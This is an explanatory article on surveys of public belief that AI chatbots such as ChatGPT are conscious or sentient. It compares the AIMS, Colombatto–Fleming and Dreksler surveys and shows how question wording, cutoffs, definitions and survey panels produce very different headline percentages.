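# Surveys of public belief that AI chatbots are conscious

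## What the surveys ask and how answers become percentages

Since 2021, researchers have asked samples of the public, mostly US adults, whether AI systems such as ChatGPT are conscious or sentient, and their results differ widely. The University of Waterloo reported that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, based on a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that about one in five adults think some existing AI is sentient. That figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run since 2021. Both figures are cited as the share of people who think AI is conscious.

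Most of the gap of more than forty points comes from how the questions were worded and the answers counted. Country and year don't explain it, because both figures come from American adults surveyed in 2023.

The question had become public in 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's internal conversational system, LaMDA, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, as *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts, but the press covered it widely.

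### Terms

Philosophers use "consciousness" here, also called phenomenal consciousness, to mean subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, gives the example of seeing a white wall, an experience that need not be pleasant or unpleasant. A being with only neutral experiences would be conscious but not sentient. People often confuse the two, which matters because many ethicists hold that sentience is enough to give a being moral status.

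*AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system has experience from the question of whether, and on what basis, people ascribe experience to it. Opinion surveys can address only the second. They collect attributions, which are statements or ratings that ascribe a mental state to a system, whether or not it has one. Peters uses "attribution" only for the outward expression, since a person can say that ChatGPT is conscious without thinking so.

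These surveys belong to the wider field of mind perception, which studies the mental capacities people see in other beings and things. Researchers in the field have found that people judge minds on more than one dimension. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT on twenty mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, experience, which covers feelings and emotions such as happiness, and intelligence, which some authors call agency and which includes planning. A respondent can rate ChatGPT high on planning and see no happiness in it. News accounts easily blur the two groups. Waterloo's announcement gave "feelings and memories" as examples of subjective experiences, although ratings of memory went with intelligence in the 2025 study.

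### Three formats, and where the unsure end up

The two-thirds figure comes from a rating. Colombatto and colleagues used the same format in 2025, asking respondents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The scale has no point for "not sure". Someone who doubts that ChatGPT is conscious but isn't certain might choose 5 or 10, and someone with no idea might choose 50. If researchers report the share of respondents who chose a number above 1, both people count the same as someone who chose 100. In the 2023 survey, a third of the sample chose 1, and the two-thirds figure is the share who chose a higher number.

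It is also unclear what a rating of 30 means. It could be a 30% suspicion that ChatGPT is conscious, or full confidence that ChatGPT is dimly conscious. Descriptions of the 2023 result have used both readings, and some have gone beyond them. Colombatto and colleagues write that a majority attributes "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. The university's announcement says "some degree of consciousness" and quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Peters, citing the same survey, writes that a majority of participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious, but a rating as low as 3 is hardly such a claim. The "possibility" wording is closest to the scale, whose end labels concern how clear it is whether ChatGPT is conscious.

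AIMS uses a different format. Its question is whether any sentient robots or AIs exist now, and respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. The headline figure is the share of all respondents who answer yes. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the 2024 round, in which 17% of the nationally representative sample answered yes, 45% no and 38% not sure. If the survey had offered only yes and no, and everyone who had taken a side kept to it, the yes share could have been anywhere from 17% to 55%, depending on how the unsure split. Leaving the unsure out of the base would give 27%.

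In the last format, respondents give a probability. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 and asked about half of them how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. The instructions defined 0% as certainty that no such system existed and 50% as equally likely either way. Respondents can express doubt with a low number such as 10%, but an answer of 50% can come from someone who is torn or from someone who has no idea. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. At least a quarter of the respondents gave 0%, and at least a quarter gave 25% or more.

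Someone has to pick a cutoff before such data can give a "share who believe". A cutoff just above zero would put at least half of the sample in that share, and a cutoff at even odds would put at most a quarter in it.

The other half of the sample was asked to name the years by which such a system would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. This version had no option for people who think that will never happen, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

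### Conscious in what sense, and which AI?

Colombatto's respondents judged ChatGPT, while AIMS covers robots and AIs of any kind, and Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system. A broad target ought to draw more agreement, because a person who thinks ChatGPT is an empty text predictor may still suspect that some robot or unreleased system is conscious. The ratings in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* fit this, since respondents saw less mind in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, than in AI in general. Yet the narrow question about ChatGPT produced the two-thirds, and the broad one produced the one in five, so the difference in target makes the gap harder to explain. The obvious candidate for an explanation is the cutoff, because the two-thirds includes every rating above the lowest, while the one in five includes only people who answered yes.

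Definitions can lower the share of respondents who say yes. The AIMS question is about sentience, which requires happiness, suffering or something like them, so a respondent could think that ChatGPT has some experience and still answer no. Dreksler and colleagues used the broad term "subjective experience" and told respondents that it covered perceiving as well as feeling, including pleasure and pain. Respondents could see the definition again by moving the cursor over the term. Dreksler and colleagues caution that a definition that stresses pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical.

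Even when a survey defines consciousness carefully, respondents' own understanding of the word can affect their answers. In *Consciousness*, Graziano and Christian asked 202 people, 94 of them in the United States, "In your own words, what is consciousness?" They then sorted the answers by the ideas in them. Nearly everyone (89%) described a capacity to take in, know, perceive or be aware of things, and 62% spoke of awareness. A third mentioned understanding, thought or some other deep processing of information, and 15% mentioned having knowledge. Only 16% explicitly mentioned subjective feeling or experience, which is how philosophers define the term.

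That 16% is probably too low. Subjective experience is hard to put into words, and some of the people who wrote "awareness" may have been trying to describe it. Counting everyone who mentioned awareness, sensory perception or subjective feeling raises the share to 74%, which Graziano and Christian call the most liberal estimate. They also stress that people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so someone who left experience out might well have agreed with it if prompted. But the wide range from 16% to 74% makes survey answers hard to interpret. Someone who thinks consciousness means taking in information and working something out from it has good reason to give ChatGPT a high rating, and may not be thinking about inner experience.

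Dreksler and colleagues found similar evidence. Before offering any definition, they randomly assigned members of the public to one of three words, "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency", and asked which of eight capacities a being must have for that word to apply. The answers differed significantly by word for seven of the capacities, including emotions, self-awareness and intelligence. The exception was subjective experience, which people did not associate with "consciousness" significantly more often than with "agency". The AI researchers in the same study did distinguish between the words when asked about subjective experience.

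Survey designers can explain the philosophical concept first, but Graziano and Christian caution that a clear explanation may plant the idea. The survey would then measure what people think of a concept they have just learned. Without an explanation, though, respondents may not share the concept.

### One set of answers, opposite headlines

The same answers can produce very different percentages depending on how researchers count them. In an invented example, ten people rate ChatGPT on the scale from 1 to 100 and answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 7, 15, 30, 60 and 94.

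| Way of counting | Result | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Share above the floor (any rating over 1) | 60% | Most people think ChatGPT might be conscious |
| Share above the midpoint | 20% | Only one in five lean towards a conscious ChatGPT |
| Median | 6 | The typical person is nearly sure that ChatGPT is not conscious |
| Mean | 21.5 | The average rating is low, but well clear of zero |

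All of these results are correct. The median is 6, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 5 and 7. The mean is much higher because two people answered 60 and 94, which together make up 154 of the 215 points. Without those two answers, the mean would be below 8. Cutoffs between the floor and the midpoint give other percentages. If only ratings above 10 count, the share is 40%.

These numbers are made up, but a real study shows the same pattern. In the 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% of the 410 respondents rated ChatGPT above the lowest point on the scale, but the median rating was 6 and the mean was 21.5. The 57% figure alone doesn't show that half the sample gave a rating of 6 or less.

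### Checks to make on any figure

1. Which system did the question name? A result about ChatGPT does not carry over to AI in general, nor the reverse. A name can also outlast the thing it stood for: the people who rated ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 were rating models that OpenAI has since replaced.
2. What definition did respondents read, if they read one? See whether it mentions pleasure and pain, and whether the person quoting the figure has swapped "sentient" for "conscious".
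3. Which answers could respondents choose? If there was a "not sure", find out how many took it and whether the percentage keeps them in the base.
4. Where is the cutoff? A share above the floor means little without the median beside it, or at least the share above the midpoint.
5. Who answered? Many studies recruit from a survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and panels differ. In late 2024 Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos, a sample that closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They put the same questions to 1,510 adults from the online panel Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option. On Prolific 11% said that sentient AI exists, against 17% in the Ipsos sample, and 25% were not sure, against 38%. The Prolific respondents were also much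 more familiar with AI: 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%. On the survey's broader measures of attitudes to AI, differences in demographics and in experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap between the samples, so reweighting may not repair it. Colombatto and colleagues in 2025 and Dreksler and colleagues both recruited their public samples on Prolific. If the same tilt affects their questions, a national sample would have given somewhat higher figures.

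## Ratings of ChatGPT, and how they vary with use

The two-thirds figure comes from a survey in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) recruited 300 US residents who roughly matched the population in age and gender. Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT before rating it, and the mean rating was about 26.

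Respondents also rated ChatGPT on 65 other mental states. *Perceiving Minds* (Colombatto, 2024), a set of lecture slides, shows communication, knowing and memory rated near the top, and hunger, pain and depression at the bottom. The states again fell into two groups, experience and intelligence. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it higher on experience (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match), but not on intelligence (0.03).

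Respondents who thought ChatGPT was clever did not rate it as more conscious. This eases one worry about these surveys, that people take "consciousness" to mean handling information. If most respondents had meant that, the two ratings should have risen together. The high consciousness ratings seem to come mostly from people who also see something like feeling in ChatGPT.

Colombatto and Fleming contrast their result with the view of experts, who think it highly unlikely that language models are conscious. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a neuroscientist who thinks a conscious ChatGPT highly unlikely, but not impossible, would pick a number like 3 or 5 and so join the two-thirds. The disagreement is with the people who gave much higher ratings, and there must have been many of them for the mean to reach 26.

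Two errors appeared in the press coverage, and Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, contains both. The respondents were US residents, not ChatGPT users. Of them, 40% had never used ChatGPT and another 3% had never heard of it. Futurism went further and attributed the belief to ChatGPT's "most active users". Most users may well have chosen a number above 1, since users gave higher ratings than non-users on average, but the 67% figure covers all respondents.

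The other error is the word "think", because people who gave a rating above 1 may only have been unsure. Live Science also wrote that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". The scale can't show that either, since its top label is only that ChatGPT clearly has conscious experiences, with no comparison to a person. Colombatto came close to the same reading in an interview. *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes Colombatto as saying that some respondents were willing to call ChatGPT as conscious as a human would be.

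### The second sample, a year later

For their 2025 study, Colombatto and colleagues put the same question to 410 other US adults in July and August 2024.

| | July 2023 | July and August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 300 | 410 |
| Chose 1, the floor | 33% | 43% |
| Chose a number above 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Mean rating | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Mean among those above the floor (calculated) | about 38 | about 37 |
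| Use | 43% had never used ChatGPT | Median use of AI chatbots about once a week |

The 2024 respondents rated twenty other mental states instead of 65. The ten related to intelligence averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten related to experience averaged 12. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) found a similar imbalance among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all these groups except robots.

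Consciousness ratings in the 2024 sample again rose with ratings of experience, but this time they also rose slightly with ratings of intelligence, so some respondents may have been thinking of reasoning and memory when they rated consciousness. The higher mean rating for consciousness (21.5) than for experience (12) also suggests this. Some people were more willing to attribute consciousness to ChatGPT than to attribute any of the ten listed feelings to it.

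The share of people who rated ChatGPT above 1, the lowest rating, fell by ten percentage points in thirteen months. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large between samples of these sizes, so something else probably contributed. Almost all of the change was in how many people chose 1. Those who chose a higher number gave about the same ratings in both years.

The advice-taking task that the 2024 respondents also completed does not seem to explain their lower ratings. In this task, they could change their answers to quiz questions after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, which was often wrong. About half did the task before rating ChatGPT, and they gave higher ratings (a mean of 24.2) than those who rated it first (18.7), though the difference only just reaches statistical significance and a Bayesian test was inconclusive. The respondents who rated ChatGPT first are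 the better match for the 2023 survey, and their mean is even further below that survey's 25.6.

Screening may matter more. Colombatto and colleagues dropped 82 people for failing catch questions during the advice-taking task, and the 2023 survey had no such task. Someone who clicks carelessly on a 100-point scale will rarely land on exactly 1, so removing careless people tends to raise the share who answer 1. If all 82 had stayed in and chosen numbers above 1, the 2024 share above 1 would have been 64%, close to the 2023 figure. That case is unlikely, but it shows how much of the fall a difference in screening could explain at most.

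Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples contained different kinds of people. OpenAI also changed the models behind ChatGPT between the surveys. With only two surveys and this many differences between them, the fall from 67% to 57% is weak evidence that Americans became more sceptical.

### Heavier users and higher ratings

In the 2023 survey, people who had used ChatGPT rated it as more conscious than people who hadn't. On a six-level scale of use, from never to more than once a day, consciousness ratings rose by about five points with each level, which would make a difference of about 25 points between the lowest and highest levels. Colombatto told McKenzie that the researchers had expected frequent users to give lower ratings, because they might come to see ChatGPT as a tool.

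The slope and its margin of error imply a correlation of roughly 0.3, so frequency of use accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Many frequent users must have given lower ratings than many people who had never tried ChatGPT.

A smaller survey in South Korea found almost the same correlation with use. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 adults how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, had subjective consciousness. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with frequency of chatbot use and a slightly stronger one, 0.34, with prior knowledge of language models. The second correlation counts against the idea that people see consciousness in chatbots only because they don't know how chatbots work.

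Only 9% of Kang and colleagues' respondents chose the lowest point on the five-point scale, while 46% chose one of the top two. These shares are weak evidence of what South Koreans in general believe, because nearly all the respondents were under 50, all but eight had a university degree, and they had just read 99 passages written by the model.

In the 2024 American sample, though, the link with chatbot use disappeared. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI", apps such as Replika and Character AI that people use mainly for company or role play. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were 4.5 points higher for each step up in the use of social AI. They were only 0.3 points higher for each step up in the use of chatbots, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the use of digital assistants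 was not linked to the ratings either.

Part of this may come from how the data were analyzed. The 2024 analysis put all three kinds of use into one model, so the figure for chatbots compares people who use social AI equally often. The 2023 slope doesn't appear to have been adjusted in this way. If the people who used ChatGPT most in 2023 were also the most likely to have a companion app, some of the apparent effect of ChatGPT would have been due to the apps.

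Careless answering could also produce this pattern. Most people never use social AI and many rate ChatGPT at or near 1, so a person who answers at random will tend to look like a heavy user of companion apps who thinks ChatGPT may be conscious. Random answers wouldn't create the same link for ordinary chatbots, because typical use of those is well above the bottom of the scale. The catch questions should have removed many careless respondents, but a few who remained would be enough to exaggerate the slope.

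The late 2024 comparison between Prolific and Ipsos also doesn't support a simple link with use, because the sample with more experience of AI was less likely to say that sentient AI exists. This doesn't refute the 2023 result, since the two samples differed in other ways and the question was about sentience. But it does suggest that heavy use isn't a reliable sign that a group will believe AI is conscious.

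### Does talking to a chatbot make it seem conscious?

A survey taken at one moment can't show that talking with ChatGPT leads people to think it has a mind, as Colombatto told McKenzie. Use may raise people's ratings, people who already suspect that ChatGPT is conscious may use it more, or something else about a person could lead to both more use and higher ratings. In the University of Waterloo announcement, however, Colombatto said that the results show "a conversation alone" can lead people to think a very different sort of agent has a mind.

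Experiments can test the first of these, because the researchers decide what each participant sees. In a 2023 preprint, Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone found that as few as three of ChatGPT's answers raised people's ratings of its mental capacities. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) covers exposure to several models. One of the three researchers describes this work for general readers in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026). In four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers and others talked with it themselves, and afterwards they attributed more mind to it.

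Exposure to ChatGPT most clearly raised ratings of its agency, or intelligence, and only sometimes raised ratings of its capacity for experience. This limits what the experiments can explain about the belief that ChatGPT is conscious, because consciousness ratings follow ratings of experience much more closely than ratings of intelligence.

In the experiments, reading selected examples sometimes raised ratings more than talking with the chatbot did, which is hard to explain if conversation itself is what raises them. The co-author's explanation is that people who could ask anything mostly asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the selected examples showed humour and creativity.

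Kang and colleagues' study of text supports that explanation. The study used 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three of the researchers scored each passage on eight features, including fluency, empathy and displayed knowledge. Respondents, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each one made the AI seem. Because every respondent rated every passage, the researchers could work out which features went with higher or lower ratings for each person.

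The eight features together predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people. The model tended to seem more conscious when it reflected on its own internal states, an effect that was clear in 39 people. Expressing its own emotions had the same effect, which was clear in 35. Displays of knowledge also affected the ratings of 39 people, mostly by lowering them. No feature had a clear effect on as many as a third of the people, and the same feature could affect people in opposite ways. Fluent writing, for example, made the model seem more conscious to one group and less so to another.

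The passages came from real output and were not rewritten to change only their emotional content, so a passage about the model's feelings may differ from one about tax law in ways that the eight scores miss. Even so, the pattern would help explain the 2024 result, in which social AI use went with higher ratings and ordinary chatbot use did not. Someone who asks ChatGPT for facts mostly sees the kind of text that lowers the impression of consciousness, while someone who chats every evening with a companion app sees plenty of emotion and talk about inner life. The kind of use may therefore matter more than the amount.

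The most direct test of that idea gives it modest support. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports an experiment in which 52 people talked with an AI chatbot as they would with a friend over several days, and kept a journal for comparison. They rated AI chatbots as more alive and lifelike after the conversations than after the journaling (3.28 against 3.00), though a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for this effect. Their ratings of how humanlike chatbots are also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Calling a chatbot lifelike is also a weaker claim than calling it conscious.

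The reverse explanation, that attributing consciousness to an AI leads people to use it more, is plausible for companion apps but much less so for ordinary chatbots. Someone who suspects that an AI can feel has a reason to seek its company, but no obvious reason to have it draft emails. None of the experiments above tests this explanation, since they all start by changing what people see rather than what they believe.

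There is better evidence for other personal causes. According to QOSHE's account, people with a stronger general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things also saw more mind in chatbots. Loneliness may matter too. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that it predicted higher ratings of experience in language models, though not of agency, and that the effect depended on how much prior exposure people had. Lonely people are likely to use companion apps, so loneliness could produce at least part of the link between social AI and consciousness ratings without the apps changing anyone's beliefs. In Kang and colleagues' sample, an interest in AI might similarly lead people both to use chatbots and to take the idea of a conscious one seriously.

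Differences in what people read in the news are a less likely explanation. Stone showed participants news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation, and the wording did not affect the mental capacities they attributed to the models. One story is much less exposure than years of headlines, but just three chatbot answers did have an effect.

### More users, but not more attribution

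The mean consciousness rating fell by four points between 2023 and 2024, and the share of ratings above the scale's minimum also fell, even though chatbot use had spread. In the 2023 sample, 43% had never used ChatGPT, while a year later the median respondent used some AI chatbot about once a week. If use raised ratings by as much as the 2023 slope suggests, an average increase of even one step on the use scale should have raised the mean by about five points.

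The different samples and screening could hide a small rise but are less likely to hide a large one. Most of the link between use and attribution in 2023 therefore probably came from who was using ChatGPT that early, or how they were using it, rather than how many hours they spent with it. It's also possible that a first encounter raises people's ratings and the effect then wears off, which experiments with a few minutes of exposure would miss.

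To tell these apart, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over months as their habits change. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this for future work.

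## Yes-or-no and probability questions put to national samples

The ratings of ChatGPT come from two samples of a few hundred people. AIMS has asked larger samples a more direct question over a longer period. Its first wave surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The second surveyed 1,169 in April and May 2023, and a supplementary survey included another 1,099 by July.

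*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* drew each sample from several large survey panels and balanced it against the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, income and education. The researchers weighted the answers to correct any remaining imbalance and excluded anyone who failed an attention check partway through. Respondents read short definitions of terms such as "sentience" at the start, and again at the top of every page that used them. Nobody could take part twice, so any change between waves is a difference between two groups of people.

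The main survey names few particular AI systems so that its questions would still make sense years later. That keeps the wording constant, but people may interpret it differently over time, for example by picturing a film android when asked about "robots/AIs" in 2021 and a chatbot in 2024.

### Answers that barely moved

In the spring 2023 wave of AIMS, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing robot or AI is sentient, 42.2% said none is, and 39.0% weren't sure. The yes share had not changed significantly from 18% in 2021, and it was 20% in the supplementary survey and 17% in late 2024. With samples of this size, a change has to be about three points to stand out from chance, so a smaller shift could have gone undetected. ChatGPT's release and Lemoine's claims about LaMDA both came between the 2021 and 2023 waves, but neither seems to have persuaded many Americans that sentient AI exists.

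A differently worded question gave almost the same result. In 2023, respondents were asked when robots or AIs would become sentient, and 20.0% said this had already happened.

The supplementary survey also asked whether ChatGPT was sentient. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the 2021 and 2023 results, 10% said yes. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 53% said no and 37% were not sure. When the same survey asked about any existing AI, 20% said yes, 43% said no and 37% were not sure. About half of the people who believed that some AI was sentient must therefore have had a system other than ChatGPT in mind, though the answers don't show which.

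The mean rating of AI's capacity for feelings, on a scale up to 100, rose from 33.7 in 2021 to 36.5 in 2023, a small but statistically significant increase. Large language models got a lower mean, 31.9. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared the two main waves on 93 measures and found significant differences on nine, including this one. Chance alone would produce four or five at the usual significance threshold.

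A mean of 36.5 can occur even when few people believe that AI has feelings, if a large unsure group gives ratings near the middle of the scale. As a hypothetical example, if everyone who answered no on sentience rated AI's feelings at 5, everyone who was unsure chose 50 and everyone who answered yes chose 80, the mean would be almost 37.

### Ipsos and Prolific

In late 2024, 11% of the Prolific sample and 17% of the Ipsos sample said that sentient AI exists. The share who said no differed much more, at 64% on Prolific and 45% in the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents were more likely to answer yes or no, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among respondents who gave either answer, 15% on Prolific said yes, compared with 27% in the Ipsos sample.

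Pauketat and colleagues report that the samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. The mean score on an index of mind perception was 45.6 in the Ipsos sample and 40.6 in the Prolific sample. Prolific respondents were more likely to think that sentient AI was possible (41% against 35%) but less likely to think that it already existed. In each sample, 25% thought it was impossible.

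Measured differences between the two samples do not explain the gap in mind perception. About half of the Prolific sample had a bachelor's degree or more, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents were also more liberal and less religious, and they read and watched more about AI. Pauketat and colleagues estimated that these and other measured differences should have made the Prolific sample score about two points higher than the Ipsos sample on mind perception, but it scored five points lower.

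People with more exposure to AI, in the media and elsewhere, tended to perceive more mind in it. The Prolific sample had more of these people, yet it perceived less mind in AI on average. A pattern among individuals can therefore fail to hold between samples, which may be why the 2023 link between chatbot use and consciousness ratings doesn't show up in a comparison of the two panels.

On one question about sentience, the share of yes answers was about one and a half times as high in the Ipsos sample as in the Prolific sample. That ratio may not apply to a 100-point rating of ChatGPT, so researchers can't simply scale up the results of Prolific studies. Comparisons between two groups within one Prolific sample should be less distorted, provided that the panel's bias affects both groups in the same way.

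The Ipsos figure is still inexact, even though its sample matches the census more closely, because some respondents may answer without reading the question. If a tenth of a sample picked one of the three answers at random, those people would account for about three points of the yes share. Attention checks catch some of them. Because the true share is low, a panel with more careless respondents will tend to show more belief in sentient AI than another panel whose members hold the same views.

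The Sentience Institute collected data for another AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from them.

### Do AI researchers see it differently?

AIMS surveys only the public, but Dreksler and colleagues also put their questions to 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents who gave probabilities gave them for three dates.

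| Date | Public, median (mean) | AI researchers, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, when they answered | 5% (16%) | 1% (12%) |
| 2034 | 30% (36%) | 25% (34%) |
| 2100 | 60% (58%) | 70% (61%) |

For 2024, the public's and researchers' means differ by less than four percentage points, which is only just more than chance would explain. The groups differ most clearly at the upper end, where a quarter of the public gave 25% or more and a quarter of the researchers gave 10% or more. For 2100, the researchers' median is higher. Their median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 10%, compared with 25% for the public. In both groups, respondents who named years instead of probabilities gave 2050 as the year when the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 50%.

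These results weaken the idea that the public is credulous and experts are sceptical. The researchers' median estimate for 2024 was 1%, so at least half of them gave a probability above zero. Counting their answers the way the ChatGPT ratings were counted would support the headline "Most AI researchers think AI might be conscious", even though the typical researcher thought it extremely unlikely.

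Dreksler and colleagues also asked for the earliest year in which AI would more likely than not have each of eight capacities. The shares who chose 2024 include these:

| Capacity | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 40% |
| Perception and awareness | 25% | 41% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 17% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 8% |
| Positive or negative experiences, such as pleasure or pain | 6% | 11% |
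| Emotions | 5% | 6% |

Researchers and the public were almost level on subjective experience, but researchers were more likely to think AI could already feel something like pleasure or pain. Forty-seven percent of the public said AI would never have such experiences, compared with 21% of researchers.

The comparison is limited because only about 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. But the invitations didn't reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, so people with strong views on the subject were less likely to be especially keen to answer. Recruiting the public sample through Prolific may also have made the gap between researchers and the public look narrower than it is.

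Training in AI is also not training in the study of consciousness, and philosophers appear to differ more from the public. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. A year later, 43% of AIMS respondents said that no existing AI was sentient, and 18% said that some were. The questions differ, and the philosophers answered before ChatGPT existed, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and much of it is in the share of people who said no.

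Dreksler and colleagues also cite a survey of people at a consciousness conference in 2018 and 2019, which found that two-thirds believed machines could be conscious. The question covered current or future machines, so the result is weak evidence of what the attendees thought of the systems of the time.

Both groups overestimated other people's belief in conscious AI. Members of the public guessed that the median answer for 2034 was 50% among researchers and 40% among the public, but the actual medians were 25% and 30%. The researchers guessed 50% for both groups. Headlines about widespread belief in conscious AI may encourage such guesses, though the survey didn't test this.

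The public's forecasts were not significantly linked to how often people used generative AI, but researchers who used it more expected AI with subjective experience sooner. The median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2043 among researchers who used generative AI more than once a day and 2088 among the 27 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. This again suggests that the link between using AI and attributing consciousness to it depends on the group and the question.

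Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the median AIMS respondent guessed that sentient AI was five years away. A year later, the public sample in the study by Dreksler and colleagues gave a median probability of 30% that AI would have subjective experience, a broader idea than sentience, by 2034. People asked for a single best guess can't show how unsure they are, so their answers may make sentient AI look closer and more certain than they think it is.

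### Can the percentages be reconciled?

In the spring 2023 wave of AIMS, 57.8% of respondents answered yes or not sure. In the 2024 ratings of ChatGPT, 57% chose a number above 1, the lowest rating. The near match suggests that people who chose 1 would answer no in AIMS, and that everyone else either believes AI is conscious or isn't sure.

But those two figures come from different years and panels, and they concern different systems. Closer comparisons spoil the match.

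| What the two surveys have in common | AIMS: yes | AIMS: yes or not sure | ChatGPT rated above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither year, panel nor system | 19% | 58% | 57% |
| System and year (ChatGPT, mid-2023) | 10% | 47% | 67% |
| Panel and year (Prolific, 2024) | 11% | 36% | 57% |

Among surveys from the same year that asked about the same system or used the same panel, the share of people who answered above the lowest point on the probability scale is about twenty percentage points higher than the share who answered "yes" or "not sure" to a yes-or-no question. The 58% and 57% are therefore probably close by coincidence.

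One likely reason for the remaining gap is that people can answer "no" without being certain. A person who is 95% sure that ChatGPT isn't sentient can reasonably answer no in AIMS, yet choose a number above the lowest point on the rating scale. The difference between consciousness and sentience may also contribute. The surveys can't show how much each factor matters, because no respondent answered both surveys.

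The probability survey better supports the general idea, because it asked one sample about one concept and its results can produce both kinds of headline. At least half of the public respondents who gave a probability for 2024 put it above zero, but only 18% of the public thought it more likely than not that AI already had subjective experience.

That 18% is close to the AIMS yes share, but this comparison also needs care because the AIMS question is about sentience. The nearest capacity in the other survey is having positive or negative experiences, which only 6% thought AI already had. In the Prolific sample for AIMS, 11% said that sentient AI exists. Some of that difference may come from the other survey's list of capacities. People who see pleasure and pain listed next to intelligence and perception can say AI has the other capacities but not that one, whereas AIMS respondents have only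 the word "sentient" to express the thought that something is going on inside.

A direct test would give the same people both the 100-point scale and the yes, no and not-sure options, with the same definition and the same named system. It would show how many people who answer no still choose a number above 1, and which numbers the unsure respondents choose.

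## What an answer shows about belief, trust and moral concern

When someone rates ChatGPT at 60 or ticks "yes", researchers usually take the answer as a report of what that person believes. Peters argues that people can say "ChatGPT is conscious" with at least ten different attitudes, ranging from a company's strategic pretence through ordinary belief to delusion. Some of these attitudes commit a person only to saying the words, while others also commit them to reasoning and acting as if the words were true.

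### What might lie behind a "yes"

Pretence is mostly something companies do. Replika's owners advertise an "empathetic friend" that cares, but say on one of their help pages that the app is not sentient. Delusions, which persist despite overwhelming evidence and damage a person's life, are probably too rare to change survey percentages much. Several attitudes between pretence and delusion matter more.

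Respondents with no view of their own may give the answer they think is expected. News stories describe chatbots in psychological language, so attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT can seem to be that answer. Others may give the same answer out of group loyalty. Peters compares this to US conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist. They didn't panic, so they were apparently showing which side they were on rather than stating a belief. A member of a Replika fan forum might likewise call the app conscious to show loyalty to the group.

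A third person may be using their imagination, treating Replika's affection as real while they chat, much as people do with cartoon characters. A fourth may accept the idea as a working rule without believing it, because they don't know whether a chatbot is conscious and think it safer to treat it as if it were. Half-belief, which Peters calls "in-between belief", is harder to spot. A person may sincerely say that chatbots are conscious and yet, in a test of reaction times, be quicker to link them with words like "unaware".

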